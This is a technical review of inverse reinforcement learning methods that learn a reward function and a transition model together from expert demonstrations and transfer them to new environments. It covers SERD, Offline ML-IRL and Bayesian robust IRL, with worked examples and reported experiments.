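# Transferring learned rewards and transition models to environments where no new demonstrations can be had

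## The problem and why two models may have to be carried over

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer what an agent wants from a record of its behaviour. The agent is usually an expert, such as a driver or a pilot. The result is a reward function, which gives a numerical score to situations and actions. A machine can then plan its own behaviour to maximise its total score. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early and well-known application in which researchers inferred a helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features and then used them to train a remotely controlled helicopter.

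The problem is harder when the machine has watched the expert in one place, the *source environment*, but must act in another, the *target environment*, where nobody can supply new demonstrations. It can carry over its estimate of what the expert wants, and it may also have to carry over its estimate of how the world responds to actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) posed the problem of learning both estimates from the same demonstrations and transferring both to a new environment.

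### A small map

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Herman and colleagues built one from a satellite image divided into cells. A *state* is the cell the agent occupies, and an *action* is moving north, east, south or west, or staying put. The *transition model*, or dynamics, is the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of each next state $s'$ given state $s$ and action $a$. On open ground in their map, a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. In forest, it succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise ends at random in one of the other cells within reach, which include the agent's current cell. The *reward function* $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state and action; theirs was higher on roads and especially at the goal. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later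 rewards. At their setting of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value* is the discounted reward that an agent following it collects on average:

$$V^{\pi}_{P}(R)=\mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds. A policy's value can also be written in a form that is useful for tracing errors. Let the *occupancy* $d^{\pi}_{P}(s,a)=\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a)$ be how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Then $V^{\pi}_{P}(R)=\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}_{P}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$, so the reward for each pair contributes to the policy's value in proportion to the pair's occupancy.

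In a simplified version of the map, an agent can reach its goal by four moves through forest or by eight moves around it. Each attempt at a move earns a reward of −1, without discounting, and a failed move leaves the agent where it was. A move that succeeds with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ attempts on average. The forest route therefore takes $4/0.3 \approx 13.3$ attempts on average and the open route takes $8/0.8 = 10$, so the expert goes around the forest.

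### From behaviour back to reward

IRL runs that calculation in reverse. It starts from *demonstrations*, recorded sequences of states and expert actions, and looks for a reward that would explain them. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derived three algorithms for doing this and identified the central difficulty, that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Rewards that differ from the true one only by *potential shaping*, a change built from a function of states that leaves the optimal policy the same, fit the expert's behaviour as well as the true reward does.

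Real experts also make mistakes, and a learner that assumes a perfect expert cannot account for them. Much of the literature assumes a *soft-optimal policy* instead, under which better actions are likelier but not certain. In the version that Herman and colleagues use, it has the form

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}$$

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a)$$

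Here $Q(s,a)$ is the soft value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving soft-optimally afterwards. If the expert has two actions to choose from and their soft values differ by 1, it picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time; if they differ by 3, about 95 per cent. Many papers add a temperature that rescales these differences, and at a low temperature the policy almost always takes the best action. The learner then searches for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. $Q$ depends on both $R$ and $P$, which causes problems later.

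### Transfer regret

Write $R$ for the true reward, $P_T$ for the true dynamics of the target, and $\hat\pi$ for the *transferred policy*, the one the agent plans for the target from whatever it has learned. *Transfer regret* is

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi)=V^{\pi^{\star}}_{P_T}(R)-V^{\hat\pi}_{P_T}(R)$$

where $\pi^{\star}$ is the true optimal policy in the target. The estimates $\hat R$ and $\hat P$ shape $\hat\pi$ but play no part in the scoring. Regret is never negative, and it is zero when the transferred policy does as well as any policy could.

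Arora and Doshi evaluate a learned reward by the gap in value under the true reward, rather than by the simpler method of comparing the two rewards directly. Doubling every reward, or adding a constant to all of them, changes the numbers greatly but leaves optimal behaviour the same, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere can produce very different behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is no better, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the whole task. Transfer regret applies the same idea in the target environment, with the best policy there as the standard.

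Variants of this measure appear in the theoretical work. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of transition models if the loss is at most $\varepsilon$ under every model in the set. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise score a reward by its worst case over a set of dynamics. Their definition of value includes a bonus for randomness (entropy), so the soft-optimal policy counts as optimal. Without this bonus, a soft-optimal policy usually has some regret even when the agent's models are perfect, so figures from the two definitions are not directly comparable.

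### Why not copy the policy?

The simplest way to learn from an expert is to copy what the expert does in each state. *Behavioural cloning* does this by supervised learning and needs no reward. It can work well in the source environment.

On a second map, the forest crossing still takes four moves, but the way around takes fourteen. The forest route still takes 13.3 attempts on average, while the open route takes $14/0.8 = 17.5$, so the best policy goes through the trees. An agent that copied the expert's habit of going around has a regret of about 4.2. The copied policy does not include the expert's reason for going around, which was to save time. The reward of −1 per attempt captures that reason and is equally correct on both maps.

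Ng and Russell made this argument central to the field. They called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Arora and Doshi trace the argument to Stuart Russell's earlier work: even a small change in the transition model's noise probably makes a learned policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it, while the reward stays the same. If the new environment has extra states, the learner can extend the reward to cover them.

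Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested the claim on two tasks in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and between training and testing they moved the wall to block the old route. The copied policy still headed down that route. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and they then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. The copied policy had been close to optimal on the intact ant, but it failed to move the damaged one forward and scored −58.8. A new policy trained on the transferred reward scored 130.3, with the ant turning to face forward and crawling on its hind legs. This was still well below the 315.5 achieved by training on the true reward. The transfer also worked only when they restricted the learned reward to depend on the state alone. When the reward could also depend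 on the action, the point headed down the blocked route, as it had under the copied policy.

In a recent experiment, Villin and colleagues gave several learners 100 expert trajectories each in small random MDPs (20 states, 5 actions) and scored each learner by its worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics. The table shows that loss multiplied by 100. In the "uniform" sets, every pair of source dynamics differed to a similar degree, while in the "irregular" sets, some pairs were much closer than others.

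| What the learner carried over | Uniform sets | Irregular sets |
|---|---|---|
| Policy cloned from one source | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learned from one source | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Reward learned from all sources in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned from sources the learner chose | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward learned from a single source did worse than plain copying, probably because demonstrations under one set of dynamics leave parts of the reward undetermined, and those parts can matter elsewhere. Ng and Russell identified this ambiguity. A copying method that aims for one policy robust to varied dynamics scored 4.91 on the uniform sets, not far behind the best rewards, so much of the gain on those sets may come from seeing the expert under varied conditions. On the irregular sets it scored 24.47, clearly behind the rewards learned from well-chosen sources. Transferring rewards rather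 than policies is therefore sound in principle, but it depends on having learned the right reward, and one source is often not enough for that.

### Why the reward may not be enough

To work out which route on the second map has the lower cost, an agent given the true reward still needs the probability that a forest move succeeds. The expert on the first map went around the forest, so the record may contain hardly any forest moves. If the agent guesses a success probability of 0.2, it estimates the forest route's cost at 20 and takes the open route, which costs 17.5. Even with the true reward, it then incurs the same regret of 4.2 as the agent that copied the policy.

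Herman and colleagues note that expert data contain only "demonstrations of desired behavior in desired states". Experts avoid bad states and seldom try bad actions in good ones. A soft-optimal expert occasionally strays, which helps a little. In many applications, no realistic simulator exists to fill the gaps in the data, and the learner cannot experiment in the environment itself. These gaps may not matter while the agent stays in the source environment and behaves like the expert. But Herman and colleagues observe that the optimal policy in the target environment may often visit states and take actions that the demonstrations rarely or never included.

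*Coverage* is the degree to which the data include the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Which policy matters depends on the purpose. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023), a study of IRL from fixed data sets, argues that a learner who wants to recover the expert's reward does not need data covering the whole environment, because expert behaviour occupies a limited region of it. This helps with estimating a reward in the source, but it helps much less with planning in a target where the best route leaves that region.

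The learner also needs a transition model before the move, to interpret the demonstrations. The expert's choices depend on both the reward and the dynamics, so a learner with the wrong dynamics will misread them. Suppose the learner believes that forest moves succeed as often as open ones, with probability 0.8. It then calculates a cost of 5 for the forest route on the first map, but sees that the expert chose a detour with a cost of 10. The natural explanation is that the expert dislikes trees, and to make the detour worthwhile the learner has to add a penalty of more than 1 for every attempt in the forest. If the agent uses that reward on the second map, even with the true dynamics there, the forest route appears to have a cost of more than 26, and the agent goes around. The error about the source's dynamics has led the learner to infer the wrong reward, and accurate knowledge of the target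 does not correct it. Herman and colleagues responded by estimating reward and dynamics jointly, since an expert's avoidance of a place is evidence about what would happen there.

### Why nobody can ask the expert again

If the agent could collect fresh demonstrations in the target, most of these difficulties would shrink. Often it cannot.

Cost is the most ordinary obstacle. Villin and colleagues note that a robotics laboratory can cheaply change the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles, but each demonstration takes a skilled human operator. In other cases, the expert was never available for questions. Arora and Doshi discuss a self-driving car that learns from recorded traffic data how people merge onto a motorway, and the recorded drivers can't be asked for more demonstrations. They also cite work in which an agent learned the preferences and route of patrollers, who had no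 reason to help it, in order to slip past them.

Demonstrations in the target environment may also be too dangerous to collect. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a system that will drive on city streets. A driver can demonstrate an emergency swerve on the track, but not safely among pedestrians. Other targets have no experts. A robot entering a collapsed building may face a layout that no operator has steered through, and the damaged ant had a body for which the experimenters supplied no demonstrations.

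### What the agent knows about the target

Published work makes very different assumptions about what an agent lacks besides an expert, and these assumptions determine whether a transition model has to be transferred at all.

In some work, the agent already knows the target's dynamics, so only the reward has to be transferred. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the agent has the target's exact transition model and discount factor. In the source, the learner can choose any state and action, receive a sampled next state, and see what the expert would do there. It can therefore study states the expert would never visit. Villin and colleagues also relied on known dynamics in their experiments, where they planned a new policy for each test environment using its true dynamics.

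**The agent can sample the target's dynamics.** Hao and colleagues give the agent a set of recorded transitions from the target, without rewards. The transitions need not come from an expert, but they must cover what the best target policy would do. In their test on a simulator of sepsis treatment, the agent had 25,000 episodes from the target and between 2,500 and 12,500 expert episodes from the source. This setting fits a hospital or company with plenty of routine data and few expert records. The maze and ant experiments of Fu and colleagues are similar, except that their agents practised directly in the altered simulator.

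Herman and colleagues studied an agent that had to rely on what it had learned in the source environment. It estimated a reward and a transition model on one satellite image, then had to use both to plan on a second image with forest and open ground marked. The transition model could be transferred because the researchers tied it to terrain types rather than particular cells, assuming that a terrain type such as forest has the same dynamics on both maps.

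Results obtained under one of these assumptions do not automatically hold under another. The bounds of Metelli and colleagues on lost value in the target account only for errors in the reward, because their agent plans with an exact model. In Herman's setting, the agent also loses value through errors in its planning model, and it learns its reward from poorer data because it cannot choose which source states to examine. Metelli and colleagues also assume a deterministic, optimal expert, whereas Herman assumes a soft-optimal one.

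Hao and colleagues bound the squared error in the target environment's values by a sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the number of source transitions grows, and the second shrinks as the number of target transitions grows. With no target transitions, the second term is unbounded, so the bound guarantees nothing, however many demonstrations the expert gave. Any replacement guarantee has to come from an assumption about what the two environments share.

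In Herman and colleagues' transfer test, joint estimation fit true behaviour on the new map better than the rival methods did, but it had changed both the reward estimate and the transition model. An agent that already knows the target's dynamics could benefit only from the better reward estimate, and the test did not measure how much of the improvement came from that.

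## Learning the reward and the transition model together

The simplest way to get both models from one set of demonstrations is to estimate them one after the other. The learner first calculates the share of the times the expert took action $a$ in state $s$ that led to each next state $s'$. It then runs IRL, treating these shares as the true dynamics.

Counts are unreliable for actions that the expert seldom takes, so learners often smooth them. One formula, the m-estimator with a uniform prior, adds $m$ imaginary observations and spreads them evenly over the $K$ next states within reach:

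$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{n(s,a,s')+m/K}{n(s,a)+m}$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the expert took action $a$ in state $s$, and $n(s,a,s')$ is the number of times it then ended in $s'$. Herman and colleagues used an estimator of this kind on their satellite map, where an agent can end up in five cells: its own and the four next to it. If the expert never took an action in a given state, the estimator assigns each of these cells a probability of 0.2. This is close to the true probability that a move succeeds in forest, which is 0.3, but far from the 0.8 on open ground.

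### How counting errors distort the reward

The soft-optimal model makes it possible to calculate what such an error does to the reward. Under that model, the logarithm of an action's probability equals $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Substituting the definition of $Q$ and rearranging gives

$$R(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Suppose the learner knows the expert's policy exactly and even assigns the right value to every state, but uses $\hat P$ in place of $P$. Its reward is then wrong by

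$$\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)V(s')$$

If the learner overestimates the chance that an action leads to a good state, it infers too low a reward for that action. Otherwise it could not explain why the expert took the action so rarely.

For example, suppose the expert has tried a forest move twice and succeeded both times, which happens 9 per cent of the time when the success probability is 0.3. Without smoothing, the learner estimates the probability as 1. If the cell beyond is worth 10 more than the present one, and a failed move leaves the agent where it was, the inferred reward for the move is too low by $0.99\times0.7\times10\approx6.9$. The learner could assign different values to the states and get a different reward that fits the same behaviour, but in general no choice of values removes the error. The error also spreads to other moves,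 because most IRL methods describe the reward as a weighted sum of a few features, such as brightness or distance from a wall, and the learner can lower the reward of one move only by changing weights that apply across the whole map.

Herman's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives a household example of how a wrong transition model can lead to a wrong reward. A user walks around a carpet that would slow a robot down, and a robot that assumes the floor is the same everywhere concludes that the user likes to walk close to the walls or windows.

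More demonstrations of the same kind would not help much, because expert records are poorly suited to the counting stage. Mu and Su note in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023) that learning a good transition model requires trajectories that are as diverse as possible, but not necessarily optimal actions. An expert's trajectories are close to optimal but all alike. Mu and Su add that an agent that plans directly in a model learned from demonstrations can perform arbitrarily badly, since the data may not cover the state space.

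### Three sets of parameters

Herman and colleagues called their alternative Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics (SERD). It starts from the observation that a demonstration contains two kinds of evidence. The recorded transitions show how the world responded, while the recorded actions show what the expert wanted and how the expert expected the world to respond. The expert's expectations may be wrong, so the general form of SERD has three sets of unknown parameters:

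- $\theta_R$, the weights of the reward function, which is a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a)=\theta_R^{\top}f(s,a)$;
- $\theta_{T_A}$, the parameters of the dynamics that the expert believes in;
- $\theta_T$, the parameters of the real dynamics.

Together they determine how probable the set of demonstrations $D$ is:

$$P(D\mid\theta)=\prod_{\tau\in D}P(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;P_{\theta_T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

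For each trajectory $\tau$, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the starting state, every action and every transition. The action probabilities depend on the reward weights and the expert's beliefs, and the transition probabilities depend only on the real dynamics. A two-stage learner fits the dynamics to the transitions, then fits the reward to the actions with the dynamics held fixed. SERD maximizes the whole product over all the parameters together.

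Any differentiable model of the expert's policy can supply the action probabilities. Herman and colleagues worked out the case of maximum discounted causal entropy IRL, an existing method that assumes a soft-optimal expert and known dynamics. The soft values are the ones introduced earlier, except that $Q$ now uses the expert's beliefs in place of the true transition model:

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=\theta_R^{\top}f(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_{\theta_{T_A}}(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\theta(s')$$

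The logarithm of the product is a sum, and if the learner keeps all three sets of parameters separate, the real dynamics appear only in the transition terms. The best estimate of $\theta_T$ is then the one that the recorded transitions would give on their own. The expert's actions can improve this estimate only if the learner assumes some connection between the expert's beliefs about the dynamics and the true dynamics. In their experiments, Herman and colleagues made the strongest such assumption. They gave the expert complete knowledge of the true dynamics and set $\theta_{T_A}=\theta_T$, so the same parameters had to explain both the actions and the transitions.

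### Finding the best parameters

SERD improves its estimates by gradient ascent, which means that it repeatedly changes every parameter a little in the direction that makes the demonstrations more probable. For the recorded actions, that direction is

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta_i}=\frac{\partial Q_\theta(s,a)}{\partial\theta_i}-\sum_{a'}\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)\frac{\partial Q_\theta(s,a')}{\partial\theta_i}$$

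A change in a parameter makes the expert's action more probable only if it raises the soft value of that action by more than the average over the actions available. The effect on the soft value itself has three parts:

$$\frac{\partial Q_\theta(s,a)}{\partial\theta_i}=\frac{\partial\,\theta_R^{\top}f(s,a)}{\partial\theta_i}+\gamma\sum_{s'}\frac{\partial P_{\theta_{T_A}}(s'\mid s,a)}{\partial\theta_i}V_\theta(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_{\theta_{T_A}}(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\frac{\partial Q_\theta(s',a')}{\partial\theta_i}$$

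The first part is the effect on the immediate reward, which is zero for a dynamics parameter. The second is the effect of moving probability towards more or less valuable next states, which is zero for a reward weight. The third carries the effects on later decisions back to the present one, so a parameter that describes forest moves can change the soft value of an action taken many steps before the expert reaches the forest.

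The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Estimate the dynamics from the recorded transitions and choose initial reward weights.
2. Apply the soft value equations repeatedly until $Q$ stops changing.
3. Compute the policy from $Q$.
4. Apply the equation for the gradient of $Q$ repeatedly until that stops changing too.
5. Add up the gradients for all the recorded actions and transitions, and move the parameters a small step in that direction.
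6. Return to step 2, and stop when the parameters have settled.

Herman and colleagues proved that the updates in steps 2 and 4 are *contractions*, which means that applying either update to two different tables of numbers shrinks the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its size. Each update therefore has exactly one solution, and repeating the update converges to that solution from any starting point. At a discount of 0.99, about 460 passes are enough to reduce an initial error to a hundredth of its size. They also proved that the final $Q$ is differentiable, so the gradient in step 4 exists.

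A learner could instead solve for the gradient directly, since the equation is linear. By their count, the number of operations per parameter then grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, rather than the square for a single pass of the update. With 400 cells and 5 actions, the direct solution takes eight billion operations per parameter, and a single pass takes four million. Repeated passes also save work between rounds, because the learner can start from the previous round's solution.

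The proofs show that the learner can compute the gradient, but they do not cover the outer loop, which uses it for gradient ascent. The ascent may stop at a local maximum that is not global, and even the global maximum may not correspond to the true reward and dynamics. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* proves a stronger result for a simpler problem. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the learner holds its transition model fixed, every stationary point is a global optimum of the objective it uses. That proof does not extend to SERD, which changes the transition model during the ascent.

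### What an avoided action reveals

Herman and colleagues write that their method allows conclusions even about parts of the transition model "that were never observed". A small example shows how this can happen.

At the edge of a forest, the expert can go around, which has a soft value of 5, or try to go through. Success leads to a cell worth 10 and failure to one worth 0. If we ignore discounting and any immediate reward, a forest move that succeeds with probability $p$ has a soft value of $10p$. A soft-optimal expert would choose the forest about 95 per cent of the time if $p$ were 0.8, and about 12 per cent of the time if $p$ were 0.3. If the expert passes this spot twenty times, the chance that it always goes around is about 8 per cent with $p=0.3$ and less than one in $10^{26}$ with $p=0.8$. A learner that sees the expert go around all twenty times can therefore rule out that forest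 is as easy to cross as open ground, even without having seen a forest move.

A forest that nobody can cross, with $p=0$, explains the twenty detours even better, giving them a probability of 87 per cent. When the expert always avoids an action, the demonstrations therefore put only an upper limit on how well it can turn out, and any more precise estimate has to come from another source. In SERD it can come from shared parameters. If one transition model covers every forest cell, a few forest moves by an imperfect expert in another part of the map are also evidence about the forest avoided here.

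The detours have a second explanation. If $p$ is 0.8 but entering the forest carries a penalty of 5, the forest move has a soft value of 3, the same as with $p=0.3$ and no penalty. The learner could not tell these two cases apart from any number of visits to this spot. It needs other decisions in which the penalty and the success probability have different effects, or limits on the rewards it may consider.

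### The experiment on the satellite map

Herman and colleagues tested SERD on the first of their satellite images. The true reward had two features, each with a weight of 6: the grey value of the image, scaled from 0 to 1, and an indicator for the goal cell. They computed the soft-optimal policy for this reward and drew sets of demonstrations of different sizes from it.

The learner had one transition model for each of the four directions in forest, one for each direction on open ground, and a single model for staying put. Each of these nine models had one parameter for each of five possible outcomes, making 45 in total. These allow only 36 independent adjustments, because adding the same amount to all five parameters of one model leaves its probabilities unchanged.

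The comparison also included maximum discounted causal entropy IRL and relative entropy IRL. The first used the same model of the expert as SERD but kept the transition model it estimated by counting. Relative entropy IRL reweights sample trajectories from a known policy until they match the expert's features, without solving the planning problem. Since only expert data were available, Herman and colleagues generated these samples from the estimated dynamics and an estimate of the expert's policy. Every method started from random reward weights between −10 and 10.

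SERD did better on all three measures: the probability of new demonstrations under the learned models, and the distances of the estimated dynamics and the estimated policy from the true ones. On the first measure, the advantage was statistically significant ($p<0.05$) with more than three demonstrations. The difference was largest when data were scarce. Relative entropy IRL came last, probably because its theory does not fully account for random transitions. Herman and colleagues then used both learned models on a second map.

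The comparison with causal entropy IRL is the most informative, because the two methods differ only in whether the expert's actions can correct the transition model. But the conditions favored SERD. The simulated expert knew the true dynamics and followed exactly the policy model that the learner assumed. The learner also had the right reward features and knew which cells were forest. With only two reward features, it could make forest unattractive only through the weight on brightness, which also had to explain the expert's preference for roads. This restriction probably helped it attribute the detours to the dynamics.

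Herman's later work relaxed some of these conditions. *Simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics from noisy expert demonstrations* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) addressed imperfect demonstrations. Herman's 2020 thesis adds a version of SERD for another model of how experts choose, and several ways to build in prior knowledge. It also extends the experiments from satellite maps to a simulated robot in a crowded hallway. Herman reports that the learned models generalised well from human demonstrations and predicted real human behaviour more accurately.

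### When the expert is wrong about the world

SERD's assumption that the expert's beliefs match the real dynamics does harm when the expert is mistaken. An expert who wrongly thinks the forest is impassable will avoid it, and SERD will lower its estimate of the real success probability to match. A more general learner has to keep the believed and real dynamics separate, because it needs the first to interpret the demonstrations and the second to plan. Herman and colleagues suggested that such a learner might even outperform its expert.

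Before SERD, neuroscience had already produced evidence that experts do hold mistaken models. In *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, Golub, Chase and Yu (2013) studied a primate that moved a cursor through a brain-machine interface, a device that converts neural activity into movement. Because visual feedback arrives late, the animal has to predict where the cursor is now. They assumed that they knew the animal's goal, and estimated its internal model, its predictions and the length of the delay together. The internal model differed from the interface's true dynamics and explained the recorded neural signals significantly better than those dynamics did. A 2015 follow-up, *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, attributed 65 per cent of cursor errors to this mismatch. When the experimenters changed the interface,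 the animals' internal models changed in the same direction.

A detour can be explained by the demonstrator's reward or by their model of the dynamics, and knowing the reward rules out the first. Bayesian inverse transition learning, a more recent method for estimating dynamics from behaviour, also assumes that the reward is known. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used known rewards as a first step towards learning unknown ones. They took the real dynamics as known and watched a user perform training tasks with known rewards. They then looked for the believed dynamics that made the user's actions most probable, subject to the soft value equations. They used those believed dynamics to run ordinary IRL on new tasks with unknown rewards.

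Even when the reward is known, one task is not enough to identify the user's beliefs, because the learner can explain every action by supposing that the user expects it to lead straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks, which the same beliefs had to explain, and restricted the beliefs to outcomes that some action could really bring about. In one simulation, the user acted as if the arrow keys set the speed of a moving point, when in fact they set its acceleration. The method recovered this false belief, including the user's neglect of inertia.

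They then tested reward learning on a grid of 49 cells with a simulated user who had the controls mixed up, so that the "left" button might move the user down. Standard IRL, which assumed that the user understood the controls, failed to learn the reward, while IRL with the inferred beliefs succeeded. A variant of SERD that estimated the reward and the beliefs together, without assuming that the beliefs were correct, did better than chance but much worse than their method. Their method was also given the rewards of the training tasks, so the comparison does not establish which algorithm is better on equal data, but it does show how hard it is to separate rewards from beliefs using only behaviour in tasks where both are unknown. Reddy and colleagues remark that their method could in principle work without the known rewards, but that learning the right beliefs then usually became too difficult.

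To see whether real people have such beliefs, Reddy and colleagues had 12 participants play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The dynamics inferred from their play had a slower game speed than the real game. Reddy and colleagues used these dynamics to work out where each player was trying to go, then had the computer choose the action that would really lead there. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Reddy and colleagues point out that the slower speed may not be a false belief, since people may know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler model because they lack the capacity to plan with the true one. The distinction hardly matters for interpreting behaviour, because the learner needs the model that the person planned with,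 but it does matter if the learner treats the person's choices as evidence about the world.

### A cautious model from more data

Another response to poor counts is to keep the two stages but improve the first. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* does this with Offline ML-IRL, where ML stands for maximum likelihood. The method assumes that the learner has a separate, more varied record of transitions besides the expert's demonstrations. The first stage fits several transition models to that record. During planning, the method adds a penalty $U(s,a)$ to the reward where the models are uncertain. The second stage searches for the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable, assuming the expert plans in the estimated world and avoids its uncertain regions.

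The accompanying analysis measures the harm done by errors in the first stage. The method does not maximise the true log-likelihood $L$ of the expert's actions but an approximation $\hat L$ that is easier to compute. The gap between them has an upper limit:

$$|L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta)|\le\frac{\gamma\,C_v}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{E}}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big|P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big|\Big]$$

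Here $C_v$ is a constant and $d^E$ is the expert's distribution of states and actions. The formula includes only errors in states and actions the expert visits, so the transition data need not cover the whole environment. But the factor in front grows quickly with the discount, reaching 99 times $C_v$ at a discount of 0.99. To halve the permitted error, the learner needs four times as many transitions.

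The experiments used three simulated walking and running robots. The expert data were the same in every experiment. The transition record came from a mediocre policy ("medium"), from the training that led up to such a policy ("medium-replay"), or from a mixture that included expert trajectories ("medium-expert"). The table gives the average score as a percentage of the expert's.

| Robot | Behavioural cloning | Offline ML-IRL, medium | Offline ML-IRL, medium-replay | Offline ML-IRL, medium-expert |
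|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 80 | 70 | 87 | 95 |
| HalfCheetah | 37 | 63 | 76 | 92 |
| Walker2d | 43 | 74 | 74 | 78 |

The method did best when the transition data covered the parts of the environment the expert visited, as the analysis predicts. On Hopper with the medium data, it did worse than copying. A reward learned from the medium-expert data gave similar scores when applied to the medium-replay data, which suggests that the reward was not tied to one data set. But both data sets come from the same simulator with the same physics, so this result is not evidence about new dynamics. The theoretical guarantee also covers only the source environment, where it ensures that the learned policy is close to the expert's.

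### How much to trust the expert's knowledge

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to joint estimation and made the link between belief and reality adjustable. Their learner estimates the reward and the expert's believed dynamics $\hat P$ by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\big[\log\hat\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\lambda\log\hat P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\big]$$

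$\lambda$ sets how accurate the learner assumes the expert's model of the world to be. If it is close to zero, the learner can attribute to the expert any beliefs that help explain the expert's actions. If it is large, those beliefs have to agree with the recorded transitions, and the actions influence them only where the transitions don't determine them.

The experiment compared three settings of $\lambda$ with a two-stage learner on a 5×5 grid. The expert walked from the lower left corner to the upper right, and only the goal had a reward. Each learner received 100 trajectories of 50 steps and represented its reward as shares that add up to 1, so a perfect learner would give the goal a share of 1.

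| Learner | Share given to the goal |
|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.36 |
| Joint, $\lambda=0.001$ | 0.21 |
| Joint, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.43 |
| Joint, $\lambda=10$ | 0.41 |

With a very small $\lambda$, joint estimation did worse than counting transitions first. The learned transition model included diagonal moves, which the grid did not allow, and these tended to point towards the goal. The two-stage learner made similar mistakes, but in random directions. The bias towards the goal comes from the joint objective, which lets the learner explain the expert's actions either by raising the reward where they lead or by changing the transition model so that they lead somewhere better. With a small $\lambda$, nothing prevents the second.

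Wei and colleagues say that the smallest setting of $\lambda$ corresponds roughly to SERD. This describes a version with free beliefs fairly well, but not the experiment by Herman and colleagues. When belief and reality share the same parameters, SERD's objective weights actions and transitions equally, which amounts to $\lambda=1$. This value lies between the two settings that worked well on the grid.

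With a large $\lambda$, the learner becomes cautious instead. Wei and colleagues show that its objective is then approximately the reward the expert collected in the real world, minus the soft value of the learner's own best policy in the estimated world. The learner can increase this difference by making the estimated world worse, but only where it lacks data, so it makes unfamiliar actions look bad. The twenty detours around the forest had the same effect, since an impassable forest explained them best. Such caution is useful in the source environment because it keeps the agent close to the expert's path. In a target environment where the best route runs through the forest, it could lead the agent to reject that route.

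They also tested two versions of the method on the three simulated robots, with only 10 expert trajectories. One version (BM-IRL) solves the joint problem in full, and the other (RM-IRL) uses a simplification for large $\lambda$. The two beat the other methods, including Offline ML-IRL, in six of nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. Offline ML-IRL was clearly better on HalfCheetah with medium-replay data, probably because the data covered little of the expert's path and the joint method became too cautious. The full version usually scored higher than the simplified one but was less stable in training. The results show that joint estimation can work on problems larger than a grid, but every test took place in the environment where the data came from, so the results don't show whether the learned reward and model transfer.

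### Recent methods that keep the estimates apart

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid joint estimation. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) gives the learner a second data set, collected in the same environment by a different policy, and estimates the transition model from that alone. It leaves out the expert's data because they cover too little of the environment. Herman and colleagues started from the same problem with expert data, but they had no second data set.

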